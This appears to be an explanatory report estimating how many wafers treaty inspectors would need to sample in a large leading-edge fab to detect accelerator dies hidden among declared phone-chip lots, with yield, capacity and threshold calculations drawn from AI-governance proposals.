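# How Many Wafers Must Inspectors Check to Find Hidden AI Chips in a Leading-Edge Fab?

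## What would a hidden accelerator run look like to an inspector?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Developers need thousands of accelerators to train a leading model, and only a few chip factories, or fabs, can make the most advanced ones. Several researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would control AI by tracking accelerators, much as inspectors under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty track uranium. No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

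An operator could violate this kind of agreement by making accelerators while telling inspectors that the fab was making phone processors, since the same machines can make both. Inspectors cannot check everything a large fab makes, but they can check a random sample. Following a chip through the factory helps show how large that sample must be.

### From blank disc to accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. The usual measure of a fab's size is its wafer starts, the number of blank wafers it begins processing in a month. The base case for all the estimates here is a large fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month. Up to 25 wafers, together called a lot, move from machine to machine in one carrier. For each lot, the operator records the product and the steps already done.

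The central step is lithography. A machine projects a pattern from a plate called a mask, or reticle, onto one small rectangle of the wafer at a time until the rectangles cover the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface or lay down new material, and then the lot goes back for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer spends many weeks in the fab and passes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly.

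Each rectangle that will become a separate chip is called a die. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit. A phone processor covers roughly a square centimetre, so several fit into one exposure and a wafer holds several hundred. Accelerator designers want as much circuitry as possible, so they make their dies close to the limit. The accelerator die in the base case measures 814 mm², and a wafer holds only about 60.

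When the last layer is done, testers touch every die with fine probes to find which ones work. Dust and small process faults ruin some. The usable-die yield is the share of dies good enough to sell, including those sold with faulty parts switched off. At a yield of 60%, a wafer with 60 dies has 36 usable ones. A saw cuts the wafer up, and a packaging plant mounts the usable dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory made in other factories. If each accelerator needs two dies, 36 dies make 18 accelerators, and about 17 remain if packaging spoils 5% of them.

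High-bandwidth memory is added after the wafers leave the fab, so inspectors inside the fab would find wafers with accelerator dies on them rather than finished accelerators. They get another chance to detect the accelerators later in production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators need.

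### The swap

Suppose an agreement requires operators to declare every wafer of accelerators and inspectors to count the accelerators that come from each one. Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues works roughly this way. Monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant where monitors cannot track the chips has to stop making them, and the governing council, at first the United States and China, may cap yearly output. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

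Under the same article, parties may sell non-AI chips, including advanced ones, to one another without restriction, so a violator would want to pass its AI chips off as non-AI chips.

The operator enters a lot in the fab's records as a phone processor (the cover product), loads the lithography machines with accelerator masks, and runs the lot. Each wafer in the lot is a diverted wafer, which is recorded as carrying permitted chips but actually carries undeclared accelerator dies. The operator may not be acting alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask readers to assume a violator with the resources of a state, willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

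The records show an ordinary lot, and the carrier looks like any other. Only the wafers look different, each with about 60 large rectangles instead of several hundred small ones.

Scher and colleagues are a little inconsistent about how easy this is to spot. In their notes on Article VI they call AI chips and phone chips "easily differentiated", citing large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits as the distinguishing features. A few paragraphs earlier they write that it is difficult to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about chips that someone can open and study and the second is about sealed packages. A wafer in the middle of production falls somewhere in between. It has no memory stacks to recognise, but it also has no lid, so inspectors can see the size and layout of its dies once enough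 layers are in place.

An inspector of phone wafers mostly needs to tell a phone processor from a die eight times its size, which takes far less detail than finding a hidden circuit within a chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there is no known non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, so an inspector cannot prove that a chip contains no hidden circuit.

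### What the proposals would have inspectors do

Most of what researchers have so far specified for fabs is counting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a state that admits to having a fab but under-reports what the fab makes. Against this Baker suggests three measures:

- instruments on the chip-making machines to log production
- a watch on purchases of manufacturing materials
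- continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter and gates for undeclared shipments

Baker offers the scheme to illustrate that such checks could work, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add the cruder check of bounding a fab's possible output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart give a broader list, in which inspectors would confirm the fab's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They consider tracking new chips comparatively easy because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

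Counting wafers would catch a fab that makes more than it declares, but an agreement that relied on totals alone would miss a swap. Each diverted wafer replaces one phone wafer, so the number of wafers processed and the number of blank wafers bought both match the declaration. The carrier holding the diverted wafers leaves the fab in a declared shipment. Interviews or an audit of the masks might expose the swap, because the fab has to get the accelerator masks from somewhere and some of the staff will know about the scheme.

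Checking serial numbers would not help much either. To catch chips that have gone missing from a data centre or a store, Baker would have inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared inventory and ask to see the matching chips. This works for declared chips, but a hidden accelerator was never on the inventory, so no identifier leads to it.

Somebody therefore has to look at the wafers. Wasil and colleagues come closest to saying this when they suggest that inspectors at a fab examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production". They want inspectors to confirm that the chips contain whatever control mechanisms the parties have agreed to build in, but an inspector examining a half-finished wafer could also check what product it is on the same visit.

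A fab might not allow this. Harack and colleagues say that verifying the chip supply chain is important for many agreements, but they do not examine it in depth. They do write that companies such as TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and that the firms and their governments would resist any inspection that might reveal them. A random sample of phone wafers would also expose the work of customers who have nothing to do with AI, which would strengthen the resistance.

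Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found fab inspections in three: the reports by Wasil, by Harack, and by Scher and Thiergart, each with co-authors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking every new AI chip from fabrication onwards would be technically sufficient, with a halt to production as the last resort. The swap complicates this, because tracking can only begin once somebody has recognised the wafer as an AI product.

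### Why one wafer is enough

An accelerator pattern on a wafer declared as holding phone processors is much harder to explain innocently than a discrepancy in the wafer count. If a fab started 25 more wafers than it can show, the operator can blame breakage or a bad batch, and inspectors must decide how much breakage is believable. But no process fault turns several hundred small dies into 60 large ones. Somebody had to order the accelerator masks and deliberately load them for layer after layer.

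In a fab that makes both products legally, one innocent explanation remains, which is that workers may have mixed up two carriers. Inspectors can test this by checking whether phone wafers are in the carrier where a declared lot of accelerators should be. Once they have ruled out a mix-up, a single diverted wafer proves that the operator broke the rule. They can't tell from that wafer how many more there are, but they have grounds to switch from sampling to searching.

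A single diverted wafer is enough to show that the fab is hiding accelerators, so inspectors only need a good chance that their sample includes at least one. They don't have to estimate how many accelerators there are. The chance of including at least one diverted wafer is called the detection probability.

Suppose a fab lists 1,000 wafers, 10 of them are diverted, and inspectors examine 100 chosen at random. Each diverted wafer has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all ten stay out is about 0.9^10, or 35%. The inspectors therefore have about a 65% chance of examining at least one diverted wafer. If the operator diverts another ten the next month and the inspectors randomly sample 100 of the next 1,000, the chance that they miss the diverted wafers both times falls to about 12%.

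Inspectors have to select individual wafers at random, not whole carriers. A thousand wafers fill 40 carriers, and opening four of them and examining all 25 wafers in each would be a convenient way to check 100 wafers. But if the ten diverted wafers all travel in the same carrier, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of opening it.

The result also depends heavily on how many wafers the violator needs to divert. If one wafer in the thousand is diverted, a sample of 100 has a 10% chance of finding it; if 50 are diverted, the chance of finding at least one is above 99%. Harack and colleagues note similarly that random inspection limits chip tampering that requires many altered chips, but doesn't protect against tampering that requires only one. Hidden accelerators mostly resemble the first case. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of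 Nvidia's H100 accelerators has to be in a declared facility. One diverted wafer would yield about 17 accelerators with two large dies each, enough to exceed that limit. But by their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the size of training run that the draft prohibits. A government that wants a secret project worth the risk therefore has to divert many wafers, and each additional one makes detection more likely.

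However, Baker writes that random sampling finds violations quickly when there are many non-compliant items and compliant ones do not vastly outnumber them. The toy example easily meets this condition, but a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month may not, because a violator might need only a few hundred of the fab's 1.2 million annual wafer starts. Baker calculated sample sizes for finished AI chips using a variant of a formula by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. The wafer estimates here are this report's own calculations from the base case, not figures from the proposals above.

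## How many accelerators can a leading-edge fab make in a month?

A fab that started 100,000 wafers a month and put accelerator dies on every one would make about 1.7 million accelerators a month. That figure is the product of two estimates, the number of wafers and the roughly 17 accelerators per wafer. Chipmakers rarely publish the data an outsider would need to check either estimate. Analysts infer wafer starts from press leaks and company revenue, while the number of accelerators per wafer follows from geometry and an assumption about defects.

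### What counts as one fab

TSMC classifies its fabs by how many 300 mm wafers they can process in a month: about 10,000 for a "mini" fab, about 25,000 for a "mega" fab and more than 100,000 for a "giga" fab. The base case is therefore at the bottom of the largest class. The six gigafabs had a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers in 2025, an average of about 180,000 a month each. TSMC reports that all its plants together could process more than 17 million.

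Most of that capacity is irrelevant here, because it includes decades-old processes and accelerators need one of the newest. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. The lengths no longer match any part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser circuitry. Nvidia uses TSMC's 5 nm family for its Blackwell accelerators and the 3 nm family for their successor, Rubin. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), all the main accelerator families are moving to 3 nm in 2026.

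Press reports usually give a figure for a whole process generation, which may be made in several buildings at several sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists the buildings separately. TSMC builds each site in phases, and each phase is roughly one factory. Fab 18, in the southern Taiwanese city of Tainan, has four phases for 5 nm and four for 3 nm. The 2 nm generation is starting up in five phases at once, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung.

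The technology news site TechNode put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) gives nearly 150,000 wafer starts a month for the first half of the year, with 180,000 expected by early in the fourth quarter. Timing may explain some of the gap, since production was rising throughout.

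The 2 nm figures are less settled. In August, TrendForce reported 50,000 to 60,000 wafer starts a month for the first half of 2026 and expected nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. In mid-September, the Korean article *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) put the year-end figure at 90,000. Two weeks later, the Chinese article *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董) put it at 120,000 and attributed the increase to extra orders from Apple, Nvidia and others.

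Nearly all these numbers come from Taiwanese newspapers quoting unnamed people in the supply chain, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Tom's Hardware used a partly separate method to estimate about 90,000 wafers a month. It combined TSMC's statement that it expects 45% more capacity in the first year of 2 nm than in the first year of 3 nm with earlier reports that 3 nm reached around 60,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year. About 100,000 wafers a month is a reasonable middle figure for 2 nm at the end of 2026.

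If Fab 18 accounts for nearly all 3 nm production, 180,000 wafers a month over its four phases, each a separate building, is about 45,000 per building. For 2 nm, 100,000 over five phases is 20,000 each, and *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that one plant had already reached that level. Intel's most advanced plant, Fab 52, can probably start about 40,000. The base case of 100,000 is therefore far more than any single building makes, and describes a large site equal to two or three of TSMC's 3 nm buildings.

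Inspectors would have to decide which of these units the sampling list should cover, meaning the complete list of wafers from which they draw their sample. A list for one building could be incomplete, because a half-finished wafer can legitimately leave that building and be completed in another. TSMC runs its gigafabs through one central control system, which makes it easier to move production between them, and Chiam and colleagues report that the company is sending some steps of 3 nm production to other fabs to free up capacity.

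### Checking the press against TSMC's revenue

Wafer numbers can be estimated without relying on anonymous sources. Every quarter, TSMC publishes its revenue and the share of wafer revenue that comes from each generation. Dividing a generation's revenue by its price per wafer gives the number of wafers sold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, describes this calculation in detail in its *Methodology* and takes $20,000 as its central price for a 3 nm wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, which at that price is about 400,000 wafers, or 133,000 a month. The Korean report puts 3 nm capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the two methods give similar results.

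The price per wafer is the weak point of the estimate, because TSMC does not publish it. Epoch AI assumes a 90% chance that it lies between $17,000 and $22,000. The same revenue would buy about 470,000 wafers at $17,000 each and 364,000 at $22,000. Epoch AI checks its estimate against one from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is lower in every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts the gap at between 4% and 13% in each quarter and about 8% over the whole year. It suggests that its fixed price may explain the difference, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and the process variants they order.

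Epoch AI also estimates how many of these wafers each AI chip designer used, which involves many more guesses. It draws each uncertain input at random from a range, repeats the calculation 10,000 times and reports the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it is more confident in the annual figures than in the quarterly ones, which depend on assumptions about when each chip passed through production.

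The published series stops at the end of 2025, but the method is easy to apply to later quarters. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, with 3 nm making up 30% of wafer revenue. Wafers brought in about 84% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If that share still holds, 3 nm wafers brought in about $10.1 billion that quarter, which works out to about 169,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. This is within TechNode's range and somewhat above TrendForce's figure.

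The method works less well in the third quarter. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) gives revenue of $46.72 billion and a 3 nm share of 33%.

| Quarter | Press figures for 3 nm, wafers a month | Calculated at $20,000 a wafer | Calculated at $22,000 to $17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 133,000 | 121,000–157,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 150,000–175,000 | 169,000 | 153,000–199,000 |
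| Q3 2026 | rising towards 180,000 | 216,000 | 196,000–254,000 |

A higher wafer price is a more plausible explanation for the third-quarter revenue than shipments of 216,000 wafers a month, because TSMC's suppliers were still waiting for it to reach 180,000. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. At $23,000 a wafer, the revenue corresponds to about 188,000 wafers a month, which is much closer to the press figures. TSMC may also have run its lines beyond their nominal capacity, as Chiam and colleagues expected for the second half of 2026.

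Revenue also lags behind production, because TSMC earns it when a wafer ships, not when the wafer enters the fab. The delay matters most for a new process. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in 3% of wafer revenue, or about $1 billion. Even at the 3 nm price, which is probably too low for a newer process, that accounts for only 17,000 wafers a month, while press reports said TSMC was starting 50,000 to 60,000. A quarter later the share was 8%, enough for at most 52,000 a month. Inspectors who compared wafer starts with sales during such a ramp-up would find tens of thousands of wafers a month apparently missing that were still in production.

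For a mature process, the two methods usually agree to within 10 or 20%. This agreement is close enough to decide how large an inspection should be, but far too coarse to reveal a few hundred diverted wafers.

### How many large dies fit on a round wafer

The second half of the estimate starts with geometry. Dies are rectangles and wafers are round, so some dies at the edge are incomplete and worthless. Engineers often use this approximation for the number of whole dies:

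dies = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the usable part of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, as if no area were wasted. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a square die, √(2S) is the diagonal, so this term is the number of diagonals that fit around the circumference.

A 300 mm wafer has a narrow rim where patterns do not print reliably. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for this rim, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm. With a die of 814 mm², the first term is 83.4 and the second is 22.9. The difference is 60.5, or 60 whole dies.

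More than a quarter of the wafer's usable area is therefore lost at the edge. For a 100 mm² phone processor, the same formula gives about 613 dies and a loss of only a tenth, because smaller dies fit the wafer's curved edge more closely. The formula is approximate, and the die's shape, the grid's position on the wafer and the space the saw needs between dies could each change the count by a few.

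The 814 mm² figure is the published die size of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator with a single large die. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that the newer Blackwell and Rubin each combine two dies made as large as lithography allows. If that means the full reticle limit of 858 mm², the formula gives 56.8, so 56 whole dies fit instead of 60. Not knowing Rubin's exact dimensions therefore changes the count by at most about 7%.

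Nvidia's naming could lead someone to miscount accelerators by a factor of two. In 2025 the company announced a Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of dies in it, but in 2026 it went back to NVL72, after the number of packages. The rack has 72 packages of two dies each under either name. An agreement that limits "GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia's accelerators developed from) would have to specify whether it counts dies or packages. Here an accelerator means the finished package with both dies.

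### How many of the dies work

A die fails if a defect lands on a critical part of it, so larger dies are more likely to fail. We assume a process leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre, because chipmakers keep the real figures confidential. At that rate, a die of 814 mm² (8.14 cm²) has 0.814 defects on average.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects are independent and equally likely to land anywhere. The number of defects on a die then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the density of defects. With AD at 0.814, about 44% of the dies have no defects. For a phone processor of one square centimetre, the same formula gives 90%.

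Real defects tend to cluster. One wafer may pass through a dirty machine while the next stays clean, or one side of a wafer may come out worse than the other. In the 1960s the engineer B. T. Murphy proposed a model that lets the density vary around its average:

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD))/(AD))²

This gives 47%, slightly higher than the Poisson result, because clustered defects often hit a die that another defect has already ruined, leaving more dies untouched. The choice of model matters much less than the uncertainty in the defect density.

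Both models count only flawless dies, but manufacturers also sell many flawed ones. An accelerator die consists largely of copies of the same processing block. If a defect ruins one block, the manufacturer can switch that block off and still sell the die. Nvidia designed the H100 die with 144 blocks and sells the main version with 132 active, so up to 12 can be faulty without affecting the product. A defect in circuitry that the whole die shares can still ruin the die.

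Under the Poisson model, 44% of dies have no defect, 36% have exactly one, 15% have two and 5% have more. On a wafer with 60 dies, that means about 27 flawless dies and 22 with a single defect. To reach the base case's usable-die yield of 60%, or 36 dies, the manufacturer only has to salvage nine of those 22. If it could salvage them all, the yield would be about 80%.

Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85% and notes that they fall as dies get larger, so 60% is plausible for a die close to the reticle limit. But a violator might well get a higher yield on a mature process with a design that tolerates many faults. The operator knows the true yield and inspectors may not, so the operator could report a false one.

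### From usable dies to finished accelerators

The base case assumes 36 usable dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator and a 5% packaging loss, which gives 17.1 accelerators per wafer. The 5% may be slightly optimistic for the newest designs, most of which TSMC packages with a technology called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that packaging succeeds 95 to 99% of the time with the older version of CoWoS and somewhat less often with the version used for Blackwell. Raising the loss to 10% would reduce the violator's output by about one accelerator per wafer, so yield in the fab matters more.

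| Die area | Usable-die yield | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators a month from 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 814 mm² | 44% (flawless dies only) | 13 | 1.3 million |
| 814 mm² | 50% | 14 | 1.4 million |
| 814 mm² | 60% (base case) | 17 | 1.7 million |
| 814 mm² | 85% | 24 | 2.4 million |
| 858 mm² | 60% | 16 | 1.6 million |

A yield above the base case would make the inspectors' job harder, because the violator could make the same number of accelerators from fewer wafers. At a yield of 85%, 10,000 hidden accelerators would take about 410 wafers, instead of 585 in the base case.

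One published estimate is hard to reconcile with any row of the table. Chiam and colleagues expect smartphones to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. They calculate that if TSMC gave a quarter of those wafers (about 109,000) to accelerators instead, they would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is about 14 TPUs per wafer, not far from the base case, but only about six Rubins.

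Low yield is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A wafer with 60 dies would produce only six Rubins if the yield were about 22%, less than half the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Chiam and colleagues may also be counting other chips. Nvidia makes Rubin's companion processor, Vera, on 3 nm too, along with the switches that connect the accelerators, and a complete system needs all of them. A violator might avoid making some of these by using ordinary processors and switches that it could obtain legally. If six per wafer is right, hiding a given number of Rubins would take nearly three times as many wafers as the base case assumes, and a random sample would be correspondingly more likely to include one of those wafers.

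The fab could make 1.7 million accelerators a month if nothing else limited production. In practice, there would not be enough memory. Each Rubin accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Even at $12 a gigabyte, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes for an older type, 1.7 million accelerators a month would need nearly $18 billion of memory a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the entire world market for high-bandwidth memory was $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A violator that diverts a small share of the fab's wafers would need far less memory, so the wafer estimate is still the relevant one for a hidden run.

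### How many of the wafers already carry AI chips

A violator can hide accelerators only among wafers meant for other chips, and those wafers are becoming scarce on the 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators and the processors and networking chips that work alongside them. Most of the rest goes into phones and personal computers, and many phone makers are moving to 2 nm.

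The increase is recent. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Its *Methodology* gives about 10%, partly because it assumes a different delay between making a wafer and selling the finished chip. Both percentages are lower than those of Chiam and colleagues, partly because Epoch AI includes 5 nm wafers in the total and leaves out companion chips. But much of the increase is real, since Nvidia and Amazon are only now moving their main accelerators to 3 nm. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together.

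If a fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month had the product mix that Chiam and colleagues expect, about 40,000 wafers a month would be available as cover in 2026 and 14,000 in 2027. Inspectors would have fewer phone wafers to search but would also have to account for every declared accelerator. An agreement that capped accelerator production would shift the mix back toward other products, because the fab would want to fill the idle capacity with chips it could still sell. In a fab that makes no declared accelerators, all 100,000 wafers a month could serve as cover, and over a year inspectors would have to sample from 1.2 million.

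## How many wafers would a violator have to divert?

Before inspectors can choose a sample size, they must decide the smallest number of hidden accelerators they need to be able to detect, called the goal quantity. This number determines how many wafers a violator would have to divert, which in turn determines the sample size. Ten accelerators would take one of the fab's 1.2 million wafers a year, while a million would take tens of thousands.

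### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons, had to make the same choice. A plant that processes tonnes of plutonium can't account for every gram, because some of it sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. The IAEA therefore set a "significant quantity" for each material, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg allows for some waste. An experienced designer could manage with less, so the figure is partly a convention.

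Setting a significant quantity means accepting that smaller diversions may go unnoticed. Baker mentions reports of tiny amounts, far below what the safeguards were meant to catch, going missing from safeguarded facilities in Yugoslavia and South Korea. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a whole significant quantity from a safeguarded facility.

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent figure for accelerators, and choosing one would be harder. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium however long its builders wait, but AI training needs no minimum number of accelerators, since 1,000 can do as many operations in ten months as 10,000 can in one month. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set their limits low. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the dangerous amount to fall as better algorithms get more out of the same computing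 power. A goal quantity for accelerators would therefore need regular revision, probably downwards.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators also differ from one another far more than one kilogram of plutonium differs from another. Analysts usually account for this by comparing each chip with Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalents as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that AI developers now widely use. The measure uses speeds for "dense" operations, not the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

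In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's B200 and B300, the main Blackwell accelerators, are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The base-case accelerator also combines two very large dies, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for it too. More recent shipments of Google's TPUs also average about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100-equivalents. A diverted wafer with 17.1 accelerators would therefore carry about 43 H100-equivalents.

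The measure is based on specifications, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which most of the proposals would limit. A violator's own design might be much worse than Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s, so matching a given number of B200s would take more than three times as many chips. Nvidia's newer Rubin should reduce the number needed, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

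### Thresholds in the AI proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the strictest limit, 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Seven base-case accelerators would exceed the limit and take up less than half a wafer. The limit works as a rule about which clusters to monitor, but inspectors cannot enforce it by sampling wafers at random.

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in only four of the eight proposals they compared. Two of the four prohibit computing above a set speed, which is 10^19 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations a second, so these limits equal the peak speed of roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. If the proposals mean 16-bit operations, which the H100 does half as fast, both chip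 counts double.

In a rough estimate of inspection costs, Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. Baker's only supporting example is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model trained on about 6,000 TPU v4 chips for two months. Each TPU v4 is equivalent to about 0.14 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, so 10,000 of them would equal only about 560 Blackwell accelerators, or 33 wafers. If Baker's 10,000 means current accelerators, the violator would need 585 wafers. An agreement that set its goal quantity as a number of chips, without saying which chips, would become ambiguous in the same way within a few years.

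Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents to see which ones a search would find. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on the small building that houses them, so satellites can usually spot them. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In the test they cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They warn that a state actively hiding a facility might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000.

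| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Base-case accelerators | Diverted wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: largest unmonitored cluster | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: smallest facility | 100 | 40 | 3 |
| Baker: 10,000 chips of the type that trained PaLM | 1,400 | 560 | 33 |
| Miotti and colleagues: prohibited speed | 5,000 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: usually visible to satellites | 10,000 | 4,000 | 230 |
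| Baker: 10,000 current accelerators | 25,000 | 10,000 | 585 |
| Aguirre: prohibited speed | 50,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: largest facility | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2,300 |
| Baker: 100,000 current accelerators | 250,000 | 100,000 | 5,800 |

None of the proposals converts its threshold into wafers, so the last two columns are calculated from the base case. The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, partly because some are based on what is dangerous, while those of Koopmanschap and Barten are based on what is hard to find.

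### Wafers and shares

Dividing each round number of accelerators by 17.1 gives the number of wafers a violator would have to divert in the base case.

| Hidden accelerators | H100-equivalents | Diverted wafers | Share of a year's wafer starts | Share of one month's wafer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 59 | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 585 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 5,848 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
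| 1 million | 2.5 million | 58,480 | 4.9% | 58% |

The shares are small because a large fab makes so many wafers. Ten thousand accelerators would take about 23 full carriers out of the 48,000 the fab starts in a year. At $20,000 a wafer, the operator would give up about $12 million in sales, which is trivial for a state prepared to spend billions. For a million accelerators, the lost sales would be about $1.2 billion. Even that diversion would be too small to show up in outside estimates of the fab's output.

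At the largest quantity, though, the fab's customers might notice the missing processors. A phone wafer in the base case yields about 550 working processors, so diverting 58,480 wafers would leave about 32 million processors undelivered. The operator would have to invent a buyer or explain a sudden fall in yield. For 10,000 accelerators, the shortfall is about 320,000 processors, or 0.05% of what a fab devoted to phone chips would make in a year. An ordinary change in yield could hide a shortfall of that size.

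### Which quantities would matter?

One way to judge these quantities is by how long the chips would take to complete a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half of their peak 8-bit speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second for one H100-equivalent. At that rate, ten thousand accelerators of 2.5 H100-equivalents each would perform 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second and exceed the 10^24 limit in about 11 hours.

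| Hidden accelerators | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 days | 13 years |
| 10,000 | 11 hours | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 1 hour | 7 weeks |
| 1 million | 7 minutes | 5 days |

These times are optimistic for the larger clusters, because it is difficult to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working on one model. The result for small clusters does not depend on such details. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. In theory, 1,000 accelerators could do that in under three weeks. Under an agreement as strict as theirs, diverting 59 wafers would already be a serious violation.

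The quantities look much smaller next to the industry's largest sites. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and in November still described it as the world's largest AI data centre. A violator would need about 440,000 accelerators to match it, or roughly 26,000 wafers, which is 2.1% of the fab's yearly output. A hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and one of 100,000 would have a little under a quarter. The larger cluster would still have been the largest in the world in early 2025. Big data centres also serve users, so their full capacity may not be available for a single training run.

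World production in 2026 is harder to estimate. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia made nearly two thirds. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been doubling every nine months, and at that rate they would reach about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. That projection is at least plausible, because Google's share was 22% in the earlier quarter and the 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped would be 22% of 9 million. If the trend holds to the end of the year, production in 2026 will total about 33 million H100-equivalents, or 13 million base-case accelerators. A hidden run of 10,000 accelerators would be less than 0.1% of that total, and a run of 1 million would be about 8%.

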